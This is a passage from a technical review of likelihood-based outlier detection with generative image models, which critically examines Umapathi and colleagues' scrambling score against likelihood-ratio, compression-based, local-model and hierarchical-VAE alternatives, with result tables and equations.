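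The researchers present this as speculation, and the test with smaller pieces cannot confirm it, because cutting an image into sixteen squares also creates nearly four times as many new neighbour pairs as cutting it into quarters. These pairs could lower the likelihoods of both inliers and outliers and hide the effect of the layout. The heavy losses on LSUN fit both explanations, since classrooms contain many objects in varying places and also a lot of detail that makes the new edges abrupt. Shifting the object in single-object photographs to the centre or into a corner, and comparing the scores for the same cuts, could separate the two explanations.

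Combining rotation with shuffling did not clearly improve detection. Umapathi and colleagues tested two versions, each with 20 randomly chosen combinations. In one, they applied the same rotation or reflection to all four quarters and then rearranged them, which allows 7 × 9 = 63 combinations. In the other, they rotated each quarter independently. If either transformation alone already makes the layout implausible, adding the other may have little further effect. The combination also has the disadvantages of both, because it creates new edges and changes the direction of existing ones.

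### Changes to local structure

Every transformation in both sets alters local structure at least slightly. Shaking creates seams, which can lower the likelihood even if the model makes no use of layout. Networks can learn to recognise cut-and-paste edits. *CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021) detects defects using features from a network trained to distinguish normal images from images with a patch pasted in the wrong place. A generative model has no such training, but its likelihood depends directly on how well neighbouring pixels fit together.

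Comparing the nine derangements is a simple way to check how much these edges matter. Two of them create 32 new neighbour pairs, four create 48, and three create 64. If the new edges caused most of the drop in log-likelihood, the drop should be about twice as large for the last group as for the first. If it were about the same for all nine, new edges could hardly be the main cause. The check uses only likelihoods that the score already requires. A larger drop for derangements with more new pairs would not prove that the edges caused it, because those derangements also separate more quarters that belong together.

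Stirring changes the direction of existing edges without creating new ones. A quarter turn makes horizons vertical and walls horizontal. If a collection of photographs contains more horizontal edges than vertical ones, even a model that uses only a few pixels at a time will predict the turned copies less well. A half turn keeps horizontal edges horizontal but reverses the shading. These effects help detection if only the inliers have a preferred edge direction. They can hinder it if the outliers share that preference, as other photographs often do, because the likelihoods of inliers and outliers then both fall.

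PixelCNN++ predicts each pixel from those above and to the left, so after a half turn it has to predict each part of the scene from what was originally below and to the right. This would not change the likelihood under an exact model of images that are equally common both ways up, because the product of the predictions is the same in any order. A trained model only approximates those probabilities, so it may predict better in one direction than in the other.

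Image processing can leave directional traces too. Lin and colleagues trained a network to recognise mirrored photographs. It was right 92% of the time when they shrank the pictures and 80% of the time when they used random crops. They attribute the difference to traces of JPEG compression, many of them near the corners. A generative model could learn similar traces and therefore assign lower likelihoods to rotated inliers. It would then detect outliers that had been processed differently, but not those that had been through the same software.

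These confounds weaken the claim that the score isolates long-range structure, though they don't make a high AUROC wrong. The control proposed for inverted faces, a model that sees only a few pixels in each direction, would also show how large these confounds are for stirring and shaking. Umapathi and colleagues report no such control.

### What trained detectors add

Golan and El-Yaniv trained their detector on transformed images, using 72 combinations of reflections, shifts and quarter turns in their main experiments. Blurring, sharpening and changing the brightness curve made detection worse, possibly because these changes remove important features.

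Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) compared transformations individually in *CSI*. They started with a network that learns similar features for slightly altered versions of the same image and different features for different images. They then trained it to treat a transformed copy, such as a rotated one, as a different image from the original. In each test, one class of CIFAR-10 provided the inliers and the other nine the outliers. The first column of figures shows how well the original network separated inliers from their own transformed copies, and the second shows how well the retrained network detected outliers.

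| Transformation | AUROC, inliers against their copies | AUROC, inliers against outliers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.879 |
| Edge filter | 0.692 | 0.883 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.744 | 0.893 |
| Blur | 0.760 | 0.892 |
| Covering part of the image | 0.795 | 0.885 |
| Shuffling pieces | 0.838 | 0.907 |
| Rotation | 0.852 | 0.943 |

Rotation and shuffling, which the scrambling score also uses, produced the copies easiest to distinguish from inliers and improved detection the most. When Tack and colleagues instead trained the network to treat these copies as equivalent to the originals, the AUROC fell to 0.765 for rotation and 0.731 for shuffling. This supports the concern about generative models trained on rotated copies.

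The best transformation depended on the data. When the inliers were photographs of textures and the outliers were textiles, training with Gaussian noise improved detection, while training with rotation made it worse, because a rotated texture is still a texture. Shaking would probably not help the scrambling score either, because rearranging the quarters of a uniform texture changes little except where the pieces meet. The scrambling score can't use added noise, because noise changes the local statistics that the original and scrambled images are supposed to share.

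If nobody knows which transformations suit the data, one option is to choose them at random. *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data* (Bergman and Hoshen, 2020), which introduced GOAD, uses random affine transformations, which multiply the data by a random matrix and add a random vector. They work for tables as well as images and include all rearrangements of pixels as special cases. But most of them mix distant pixels, so they would destroy the local structure that a transformation must preserve for the scrambling score to work.

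Which transformations work also depends on the type of outlier. According to *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), detectors that classify transformations work well on CIFAR-10, where the outliers are different objects, but poorly on MVTec AD, a set of real-world images used to test defect detection. A scratch on a metal part hardly changes the effect of rotating the image. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) concludes that a transformation works when it mimics the process that produces the anomalies. Its method adjusts the transformation using unlabelled images that include some anomalies, and it outperformed detectors with manually chosen settings on 41 tasks.

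This dependence makes it easy to overestimate a detector. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) argue in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* that choosing transformations selectively has made detectors of this kind look more successful than they are. Umapathi and colleagues had reasons for stirring and shaking that did not depend on outliers, such as the behaviour of inverted house numbers. But they compared piece sizes by how well each detected known outliers, so the best size may differ for other data.

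Even without sample outliers, one can measure how much each transformation lowers the log-likelihood of held-out inliers. If the drops centre on zero, as they did for inverted house numbers, that transformation adds little except noise and can be left out. A large drop is harder to interpret, since shuffling every pixel would probably produce the largest drop.

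## Detection results for PixelCNN++, Glow and VAEs

Umapathi and colleagues tested stirring and shaking on 72 pairs of inlier and outlier sets. They trained one PixelCNN++ on each of eleven image collections. The outliers for each model were the other collections of the same kind (greyscale or colour) and two artificial sets, one of random noise and one of single-colour images.

| | Inlier sets | Outlier sets per model | Pairs |
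|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | MNIST (digits), EMNIST (letters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Sign Language MNIST (hand signs), CLEVR (computer-drawn scenes of simple objects) | 6 | 30 |
| Colour | SVHN (house numbers), CelebA (faces), CompCars (cars), GTSRB (traffic signs), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), LSUN (classrooms) | 7 | 42 |

They resized every image to 32×32 pixels and computed each AUROC from 5,000 test images per set, except for the uniform greyscale set, which has only 256 images, one for each shade of grey. With 5,000 images on each side, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.95 is about 0.002, so the choice of test images hardly affects the result.

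Variation between training runs could matter more. The researchers fixed the random seed at 42 and describe only one trained model for each collection, so their results don't show how much a second run would differ. A gap of one or two hundredths between two methods may therefore mean little. Their code is public, but as of December 2026 no other group appears to have published a replication.

### PixelCNN++

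Stirring reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.95 with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers, and 0.98 with Fashion-MNIST as inliers and MNIST as outliers. Plain likelihood from the PixelCNN of Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh scored 0.113 and 0.074 on the same two pairs. The lower-tail cutoff can catch few of the outliers in either pair, so scrambling must account for nearly all the improvement.

Stirring scored close to perfectly on most greyscale pairs. Umapathi and colleagues name only one of all 72 pairs on which it fell clearly short, EMNIST against MNIST. Shaking did about as well on most datasets but was weaker with CIFAR-10 and LSUN as the inliers. The table shows how much each kind of scrambling improved AUROC, on average, over four other scores. Two are versions of Serrà and colleagues' compression-based score, one using PNG and the other using whichever of three compressors gives the smallest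 file. The last is Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio.

| Compared with | Stirring, greyscale | Stirring, colour | Shaking, greyscale | Shaking, colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | +14% | +57% | +14% | +47% |
| Compression, PNG | +6% | +14% | +7% | +7% |
| Compression, best of three | +2% | +5% | +2% | −2% |
| Likelihood ratio | +48% | +80% | +49% | +69% |

The uniform images always score exactly zero, so they rank below an inlier only if the inlier's score is positive. Near-perfect results on these pairs therefore mean that almost every inlier lost likelihood when scrambled, except where the cutoff had already rejected the uniform images. The cutoff probably rejected some of them, because the model trained on CIFAR-10 gave certain colours log-likelihoods as low as −20,000.

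Within CIFAR-10, the images with the highest stirring scores looked like typical members of their class, while those with the highest plain likelihood did not. But Umapathi and colleagues also report that colour strongly affected which images looked atypical under stirring. Colour would not have this effect on a score that measured only layout, since an image and its stirred copies contain the same colours. One possible explanation is that PixelCNN++ makes less use of layout in images with unusual colours.

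### What the percentages mean

A relative gain in AUROC depends heavily on the starting point. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 is a gain of 6%, while going from 0.50 to 0.95 is a gain of 90%. A detector that starts at chance can gain at most 100%, but one that starts below chance can gain more. For example, going from 0.113 to 0.95 is a gain of 741%. Part of that gain reflects how badly plain likelihood does on the dataset pair, since reversing its ranking would already give 0.887.

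The percentages seem to come from dividing one method's average AUROC by another's. If so, the ratio of shaking to stirring on colour images should be the same whichever method serves as the reference. The four rows of the table give 1.47/1.57, 1.07/1.14, 0.98/1.05 and 1.69/1.80, which all lie between 0.93 and 0.94. The percentages can't be plain differences in AUROC, because stirring would then lead shaking by 10 points in one row and by 7 in another. Averaging the percentage gains for the 42 colour pairs could have given a very different result, since a single gain of 741% would have added nearly 18 points to the mean.

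This makes it possible to estimate the averages themselves. Since stirring was close to perfect on nearly all pairs, suppose that it averaged 0.97 on colour images. The averages for the other methods would then be roughly:

| Method | Implied average AUROC, colour | Random pairs ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Stirring | 0.97 (assumed) | 3% |
| Compression, best of three | 0.92 | 8% |
| Shaking | 0.91 | 9% |
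| Compression, PNG | 0.85 | 15% |
| Plain likelihood | 0.62 | 38% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.54 | 46% |

The 57% gain over plain likelihood is a rise of about 0.35 in AUROC. Plain likelihood averaged somewhat better than chance, with very poor results on some dataset pairs and good results on others. The 5% gain over the best-compressor score would more than halve the share of inlier-outlier image pairs ranked in the wrong order.

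### How fair the comparisons are

The cutoff may tilt the comparison with compression in favour of scrambling. The stirring and shaking results include it, but Umapathi and colleagues describe no cutoff for the competing scores. Random noise is the outlier set in six of the 42 colour pairs, and the cutoff alone can detect it. If the compression-based score had an AUROC of 0.65 on those six pairs and stirring had 0.99, those pairs alone would put stirring 0.05 ahead in the overall average, which is its entire estimated lead.

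It is unclear whether this happened with PixelCNN++, but something similar happened with VAEs. *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods* (Chauhan, Umapathi and colleagues, 2021), by largely the same group, tested several outlier scores on VAEs and found that the compression-based score did much worse against noise when the inliers were house numbers, faces or CIFAR-10 images. The simplest remedy would be to give every method the same cutoff. Against this explanation, Umapathi and colleagues report that the best-compressor score was weak for models trained on CIFAR-10 and LSUN, where stirring did very well.

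The comparison with the likelihood ratio has a larger problem, because Umapathi's group trained its own versions of the second, "background" model that this method needs and got lower AUROCs than Ren and colleagues published.

| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio, as published | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Likelihood ratio, reimplemented | 0.75 | 0.90 |
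| Stirring | 0.98 | 0.94 |

Stirring scores 0.01 below the published figures on one pair and 0.01 above them on the other, which is a tie. It has a large average lead only over the reimplementation.

Umapathi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the more complex PixelCNN++ that Ren and colleagues used, and conclude that the likelihood ratio depends on architecture. They may be right, which would be a weakness of the method, but the background model's settings could also explain the discrepancy. Umapathi's group replaced 10% of the pixels with noise in greyscale training images and 30% in colour ones. Chauhan and colleagues' VAE study used 30% for greyscale and 10% for colour, and added a strong penalty on large weights at the suggestion of the method's inventors. According to the documentation of Alibi Detect, a software library that includes the likelihood ratio, the original paper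 also recommends considering such a penalty. The description of the PixelCNN++ experiments does not mention one.

Another reason for caution is that the reimplemented ratio did worse on average than plain likelihood. Dividing the gains in the first table shows that it was about 13% worse on colour images and 23% worse on greyscale ones. Either the ratio fails on many of these pairs or it needs better tuning, and the gains of 48% and 80% do not show which.

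### Results without the cutoff

Without the cutoff, stirring consistently failed to separate greyscale inliers from noise, with an AUROC as low as 0.55. On the other greyscale pairs, both kinds of scrambling still improved on plain likelihood in several cases but failed in some. On colour images, the lowest AUROC for stirring was 0.88 even against noise, and Umapathi and colleagues describe the improvement over plain likelihood as very large. The main result for colour photographs therefore does not depend on the cutoff.

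The failures occur because the log-likelihood of noise varies so much from one arrangement of the pixels to another. The paper's explanation is that noise images have very small likelihoods, which makes the ratio between two of them unreliable. But if both likelihoods were equally small, the difference between their logarithms would still be close to zero.

The logistic curves of PixelCNN++ show how this can happen. With a scale of 2, a pixel predicted exactly has a log-probability of about −2 nats. This falls to −26 if the prediction is off by 50 intensity levels and to −101 if it is off by 200. In a picture of a shirt, most predictions are close, and rotating the picture changes most pixels' log-probabilities only slightly. In a noise image, a pixel's neighbours carry no information about it, so the errors are large and irregular. Rotation gives each pixel a new context, so its error may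 become far larger or smaller.

These changes average zero over many noise images but do not cancel within a single one. If 1,024 terms each change by about 30 nats in a random direction, the total typically changes by $\sqrt{1024}\times 30=960$ nats. With changes of 1 nat per term, the total would change by only 32. (Real changes are not independent, so this gives only the scale of the effect.)

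A wide spread pushes the AUROC towards 0.5 even if the averages are well apart. For Gaussian scores,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Suppose that pictures of clothing have an average score of 600 with a standard deviation of 200, and that noise images average zero. If the standard deviation for noise is 400, the AUROC is 0.91. If it is 4,000, the AUROC is 0.56, because nearly half of the noise images score above almost all the clothes.

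The reason colour noise was easier to detect is unknown. Models trained on greyscale images with plain black backgrounds may make narrower predictions, so a wrong prediction would lower the log-likelihood more. Photographs also have more layout for scrambling to disturb, which could give the inliers higher scores.

### Handwriting and medical images

Stirring detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of about 0.82 when the model was trained on EMNIST letters. Umapathi and colleagues consider this a reasonable failure because many digits look like letters. They list six, including 5, which resembles S, and 8, which resembles B. Consistent with this explanation, the model predicted the pixels of digits much more accurately than those of clothes.

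No detector could be perfect on this pair, since a handwritten 0 may be indistinguishable from an O. If a detector ranked the six digits with lookalikes at chance and the other four perfectly, its AUROC would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, which stirring exceeded. Resemblance may not be the only cause of the errors, because stirring barely changed the likelihoods of letters under this model, which gave the inliers low scores. The best-compressor score had a similar AUROC, about 0.83, on the reverse task of detecting letters with a model trained on digits.

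The medical test used three collections from MedMNIST, a set of small medical images. ChestMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST contain chest X-rays of healthy and sick people, and RetinaMNIST contains photographs of the retina. Stirring and shaking each improved on plain likelihood by about 4% on average and by at most 22%. The improvement was clearest for the two X-ray collections.

The average gain was 4%, so plain likelihood may already have done well. Separating the two X-ray collections is harder than separating either from retinal images, and closer to a practical use, such as noticing that images come from a different source. It does not test disease detection, because both collections include healthy and sick patients.

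### Glow

The 2023 conference version of the paper also reports results for Glow and VAEs. The table shows the average gains over each model's plain likelihood.

| Model | Stirring, colour | Shaking, colour | Stirring, greyscale | Shaking, greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 57% | 47% | 14% | 14% |
| Glow | 17% | 38% | 6% | 11% |
| VAE | 21% | 24% | 8% | 10% |

Plain likelihood failed most clearly for the Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and LSUN, as it had with PixelCNN++. Scrambling generally improved detection, which suggests that a flow's likelihood contains some useful information about layout.

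With Glow, shaking colour images improved detection more than twice as much as stirring them, whereas stirring helped more with PixelCNN++. Umapathi and colleagues do not discuss why. Seams may be the reason, since shaking creates them and stirring does not. Flows depend heavily on nearby pixels, so Glow might assign a shaken photograph a low likelihood mainly because of its seams. This would improve detection wherever the seams are more abrupt in inliers than in outliers. The 17% gain from stirring is better evidence that Glow uses layout, though stirring also changes the direction of edges and shading.

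### VAEs

The VAE results are harder to interpret because they also include contrast stretching and the correction of the reconstruction term, two steps from the group's earlier work. The reconstruction term is biased because a VAE's decoder can give different likelihoods to two images even if it reconstructs both perfectly. For a decoder that treats each pixel value $x_i$, between 0 and 1, as a probability, Chauhan and colleagues give the log-likelihood of a perfect reconstruction as

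$$c(x)=\sum_i \big[x_i\ln x_i+(1-x_i)\ln(1-x_i)\big].$$

A black or white pixel contributes 0, and a mid-grey pixel contributes −0.69. An entirely mid-grey colour image therefore starts about 2,129 nats below a black one. The correction subtracts $c(x)$ from the log-likelihood.

Umapathi and colleagues write that both steps were necessary because scrambling is not designed to remove this bias. But $c(x)$ does not depend on where the pixel values are, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves the score unchanged. The variant they used for their decoder has a different formula, but it is also a sum over separate pixels, so it cancels too. The correction could affect the results only through the cutoff, which uses the likelihood of the original image alone. Contrast stretching, however, can change the score because it changes the image that the VAE receives.

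These two steps were already very effective without scrambling. For a VAE trained on CelebA, they raised the AUROC from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88 across the outlier sets other than noise. With Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC became perfect. The average gains for the colour VAEs were about 10% to 40%, and Chauhan and colleagues found contrast stretching essential to these gains, even if they applied it only to the test images.

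The gains of 21% and 24% in the table lie within that range. Both come from comparing scrambling plus the two extra steps with uncorrected likelihood, so scrambling could account for all, some or none of the improvement. Measuring its share would require comparing the corrected likelihood of contrast-stretched images with the scrambling score of the same images, using the same cutoff for both.

Separate evidence shows that scrambling affects a VAE's likelihood. Chauhan and colleagues flipped faces upside down, rotated cars by 90° and shifted traffic signs by up to 10 pixels, wrapping pixels around the edges. VAEs trained on the original images consistently gave the altered ones lower likelihoods. At the time, they considered this a limitation because the VAE treated familiar objects as outliers merely for being in the wrong place. The scrambling score depends on this sensitivity, but detection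 also requires outliers to lose less likelihood than inliers when scrambled, and the experiment covered only inliers.

The earlier method performed poorly on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC stayed between 0.37 and 0.66 on every outlier set except noise. Training a separate VAE on one category, such as frogs or ships, raised the average AUROC by 6 to 20 points, which suggests that the variety of images in CIFAR-10 was part of the problem.

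### Reliance on neighbouring pixels

Scrambling improved outlier detection more for PixelCNN++ than for Glow or the VAE. Umapathi and colleagues propose that it works best for models that rely most on local dependencies. They tested this on CIFAR-10 images by replacing the 3×3 neighbourhood around each pixel in turn with random values and measuring the percentage fall in log-likelihood. The fall was largest for PixelCNN++, smaller for Glow and smallest for the VAE. The average detection gains on colour images came in the same order, so they conclude that a model's reliance on local dependencies governs how well scrambling works.

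This is weak support for such a general claim. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the two rankings would match by chance one time in six. The order of Glow and the VAE is also uncertain. Averaged over stirring and shaking, the colour gains are 52% for PixelCNN++, 27.5% for Glow and 22.5% for the VAE, but one of Glow's two gains (17%) is below both of the VAE's and the other (38%) is above both. On greyscale images the VAE is slightly ahead, with 9% to Glow's 8.5%. The VAE's gains also include the effect of contrast stretching.

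The noise test may not measure reliance on neighbours, because random pixels are themselves improbable, whatever their effect on the predictions for surrounding pixels. A model that makes narrow predictions will assign them a lower likelihood than one that makes wide predictions, even if both use context equally.

Percentage changes in log-likelihood are also hard to compare across models, because PixelCNN++ assigns probabilities to 256 whole-number levels, while the VAE assigns a density to values between 0 and 1. Converting a colour image's log-likelihood from a probability to a density adds $3072\times\ln 256$, or about 17,035 nats. A typical CIFAR-10 value of −6,640 would become +10,395, and a fall of 100 nats would be 1.0% of the value instead of 1.5%. Comparing changes in nats would avoid this problem.

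The benefit of scrambling can't keep growing as a model relies more on local dependencies. A model that used only neighbouring pixels would rely on local dependencies the most, but it would have no layout information for scrambling to reveal. Scrambling should help most when local dependencies mislead plain likelihood and the model has also learned how inliers are arranged. Training several versions of PixelCNN++ that differ only in the size of the image region available to each prediction would test this directly. If the explanation is right, the gain should be small for the version with the smallest region and grow as the region widens.

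## Other quantities subtracted from the log-likelihood

Scrambling is one of several ways to correct a log-likelihood by subtraction. They share the form

$$D(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-r(x),$$

where the reference value $r(x)$ should capture whatever makes an image easy or hard to predict for reasons that have nothing to do with the training set. For scrambling, $r(x)$ is the average log-likelihood of the transformed copies, and $D(x)$ is the scrambling score divided by the number of transformations. Other detectors take the reference from a second model, a file compressor or a looser estimate by the same model.

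| Reference value | Needed besides the model | Extra work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood of scrambled copies | Nothing | 7 or 9 evaluations |
| Log-likelihood under a model of noisy images | A second trained model | 1 evaluation |
| Compressed file length, with a minus sign | A lossless compressor | 1 compression |
| Log-likelihood under a model of nearby pixels | A second trained model | 1 evaluation |
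| Looser likelihood bound | Nothing, but the model must be a VAE with several layers of latent variables | 1 pass for each bound |

A high $D(x)$ indicates an inlier in the first four rows and an outlier in the last.

### A background model trained on noisy images

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method developed for bacterial DNA. The likelihood alone barely separated known classes of bacteria from new ones (AUROC 0.626), because it depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. Plain backgrounds cause a similar problem in images. Under a PixelCNN++ trained on Fashion-MNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its proportion of black pixels.

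The method assumes that an image consists of a background part $x_B$ and a "semantic" part $x_S$, such as a shirt, and that the two are independent:

$$p_\theta(x)=p_\theta(x_B)\,p_\theta(x_S).$$

A second model $p_0$ should predict the background as well as the first but the object less well. The background terms then cancel, leaving

$$\log p_\theta(x)-\log p_0(x)\approx\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log p_0(x_S).$$

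To get such a model, Ren and colleagues train the same architecture on images in which each pixel value has a probability $\mu$, usually 0.1 to 0.2, of being replaced by a different random value. They sometimes also penalize large weights. Averaged over ten training runs, the AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The ratios were close to zero for the MNIST digits and mostly positive for the clothes, which is the same pattern that scrambling is meant to produce.

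The method needs some outliers for tuning. For the Fashion-MNIST model, Ren and colleagues chose $\mu$ and the weight penalty using NotMNIST, a set of letters in different typefaces. For the CIFAR-10 model, they used greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The final test used different outliers. Ren and colleagues suggest using simulated outliers when no real ones are available.

For comparison, they also trained a classifier to tell clean images from corrupted ones. In theory, the log-odds of a perfect classifier equal the log-ratio of the two distributions, which the two generative models estimate. Yet with Fashion-MNIST as inliers and MNIST as outliers, the classifier had an AUROC of only 0.455. A digit resembles neither a clean picture of a shirt nor a noisy one, so the result depends on how each trained network behaves far from its training data. The same concern applies to all detectors of this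 kind, including scrambling, where the outliers are neither inliers nor scrambled inliers.

### The brightness test

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) make a more direct criticism in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*. They trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and used darkened or brightened celebrity faces as outliers. They tested the likelihood ratio with several kinds of corruption for the background model. The last row gives their own score, ROSE.

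| AUROC at brightness | 0.2× | 0.6× | 1× | 1.4× | 1.8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, random noise | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
| Ratio, Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |
| ROSE | 0.954 | 0.818 | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.976 |

With random noise the ratio missed nearly all the dark faces, and with Gaussian blur it missed the bright ones. Two other kinds of blur varied less but averaged only about 0.51. ROSE needs no second model. It estimates how much the weights would have to change if the test image joined the training set, using

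$$s(x)^{\top}F^{-1}s(x),\qquad s(x)=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x),$$

where the matrix $F$ is the average of $s\,s^{\top}$ over training images. An outlier should demand a larger change.

Choi and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on one kind of synthetic outlier may fail on others. Noise and blur hardly change an image's overall brightness, so the background model doesn't learn from the corrupted training images how to treat dark or bright ones. The two models can therefore respond differently to brightness, and this difference remains in the likelihood ratio.

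This argument does not automatically apply to scrambling at test time, which has no second model. The original image and its scrambled copies are equally bright, so any effect of the pixel values alone cancels, but the remaining difference can still vary with brightness. Darkening a face to 0.2× its original brightness reduces its contrast to a fifth, which brings it closer to a single-colour image with a score of zero. That should make it easier to detect, but a much brighter face could be easier or harder to detect. For VAEs, Umapathi and colleagues stretch the contrast first, which would undo most of the effect of simply darkening an image.

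The broader point does apply to scrambling, because scrambled inliers are also a stand-in for unknown outliers. Running the brightness test on the scrambling score would show how much this matters. The ratio's failure may also be partly due to the VAE. Even with faces of normal brightness, the noise version had an AUROC below 0.5. An earlier study of VAEs found that this version had an AUROC of 0.265 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, although it works well on that pair with PixelCNN++.

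### Compressed file length

Serrà and colleagues replace the second model with a lossless compressor such as PNG. A compressor implicitly assigns probabilities to images, since a file of $b$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-b}$. If $L(x)$ is the file length in bits per dimension, and the log-likelihood is in the same units, the corrected value is

$$D(x)=\log_2 p_\theta(x)+L(x).$$

The difference is positive if the model predicts the image better than the compressor does. Serrà and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign and suggest zero as one possible threshold.

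Two results motivated the choice of file length. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file length and log-likelihood across twelve datasets was below −0.9 with every compressor tested. In a second test, averaging the pixels of random-noise images in blocks of 2×2, 4×4 and so on up to the whole image raised the log-likelihood steadily as the blocks grew, although nothing else about the images changed.

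The correction needs no training, and its only setting is the choice of compressor, which matters. The table gives AUROCs for PixelCNN++.

| Inliers and outliers | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 0.821 | 0.687 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.787 | 0.965 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.756 | 0.640 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.583 | 0.514 | 0.535 |

CIFAR-100 contains the same general kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but with different labels. Some of its classes overlap with CIFAR-10's, so no detector could separate the two sets perfectly.

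File length is also an imperfect measure of what makes an image likely. Umapathi and colleagues report that single-colour images compress to the same length, yet their log-likelihoods ranged from about −20,000 to 0. Images made of repeating colour sequences had different file lengths but similar log-likelihoods. A compressor can shorten any repetition, whatever the colours, whereas a trained model assigns some colours higher likelihoods than others.

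The single-colour images are a bigger problem for the explanation than for the detector. A log-likelihood of −20,000 is about −9.4 bits per dimension, and the file length of such an image is close to zero, so $D(x)$ lies between about −9.4 and 0. The average $D(x)$ for CIFAR-10 photographs is about +1 with FLIF, based on figures from Zhang and colleagues. All the single-colour images therefore rank as outliers, which agrees with the AUROC of 1.000 that Serrà and colleagues report for them.

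Results on newer flows are less consistent. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) applied the PNG version to a flow trained on celebrity faces. The corrected score had an AUROC of 0.224 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers and 0.077 with SVHN (house numbers), both lower than plain likelihood (0.728 and 0.179). Kim and Yoon also used PNG and got 0.800 for faces against house numbers. The two studies used different flows, so a good result for this correction on one flow does not reliably predict its result on another.

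### A model of nearby pixels

The ratio of Zhang and colleagues is the closest relative of scrambling. Its reference is the log-likelihood under their restricted PixelCNN, which sees only nearby pixels. They assume that the full model $p_f$ combines this local model $p_l$ with a non-local one:

$$p_f(x)=\frac{p_l(x)\,p_{nl}(x)}{Z},\qquad \log p_{nl}(x)=\log p_f(x)-\log p_l(x)+\log Z.$$

The constant $Z$ is the same for every image, so it does not affect the ranking. An image is likely under the product only if its texture and arrangement are both plausible, and dividing by $p_l$ leaves only the arrangement.

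The AUROC was 1.000 on Fashion-MNIST against both MNIST and Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. With CIFAR-10 as the inliers, it was 0.969 for house numbers and 0.949 for celebrity faces. The paper overstates the advantage over the compression-based score on faces, because it lists that score's CIFAR-100 figures there by mistake. It gives 0.736 for Glow and 0.535 for PixelCNN++, but the correct figures are 0.863 and 0.776.

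Zhang and colleagues also measured FLIF file lengths, so their averages show the effect of subtracting each of two references from the same model's log-likelihood. All values are in bits per dimension.

| Images | $\log_2 p$ | Minus local model | Minus compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (inliers) | −3.12 | +0.13 | +1.07 |
| SVHN | −2.13 | 0.00 | +0.80 |
| CelebA | −3.33 | +0.02 | +1.11 |

CIFAR-10 scores higher than the house numbers with both references. The faces score slightly above the inliers with the compressor, but clearly below them with the local model. All three averages in the last column are positive, so a threshold of zero would accept a typical house number as an inlier.

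The local model captures the texture of CIFAR-10 more closely than a general-purpose compressor, so less of that texture remains after the subtraction. But the local model has to be trained for each new set of inliers, and it requires a choice of neighbourhood size. If the neighbourhood is too large, the local model becomes the same as the full one and the ratio is 1 for every image. Tests on Fashion-MNIST show the effect of smaller changes in neighbourhood size.

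| Rows and columns visible | Average ratio, Fashion-MNIST | Average ratio, MNIST | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.11 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The ratios are on a log scale, in bits per dimension. The gap between the averages was widest for the smallest neighbourhood, but a wider gap does not necessarily mean a higher AUROC.

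Scrambling cancels the local part, so it needs no model of it. The two methods also differ in what they treat as local structure. The local model covers only a few pixels at a time, so a stripe or a collar ten pixels long counts as long-range structure. Shaking moves whole 16×16 quarters, and most of what lies inside a quarter cancels. The ratio may therefore detect an unfamiliar shape that fits into one quarter, which shaking would largely miss. The ratio's reference also has no seams or reversed shading.

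The average gains that Umapathi and colleagues report do not include the local model. The AUROC of 0.969 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN is slightly higher than stirring's, but it comes from a different PixelCNN. Computing both scores from the same full model would be a simple, informative test.

### Looser bounds in a hierarchical VAE

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, use a VAE with several layers of latent variables, $z_1$ to $z_L$. The lowest layer, $z_1$, holds most of the fine detail, and higher layers hold broader content. Normally the encoder infers every layer from the image. For the reference value, it infers only the layers above layer $k$, and the model fills in the lower ones from what it learned about inliers:

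$$\mathcal{L}^{>k}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p_\theta(z_{>k})}{q(z_{>k}\mid x)}\right],\qquad z_{>k}\sim q(z_{>k}\mid x),\quad z_{\le k}\sim p_\theta(z_{\le k}\mid z_{>k}).$$

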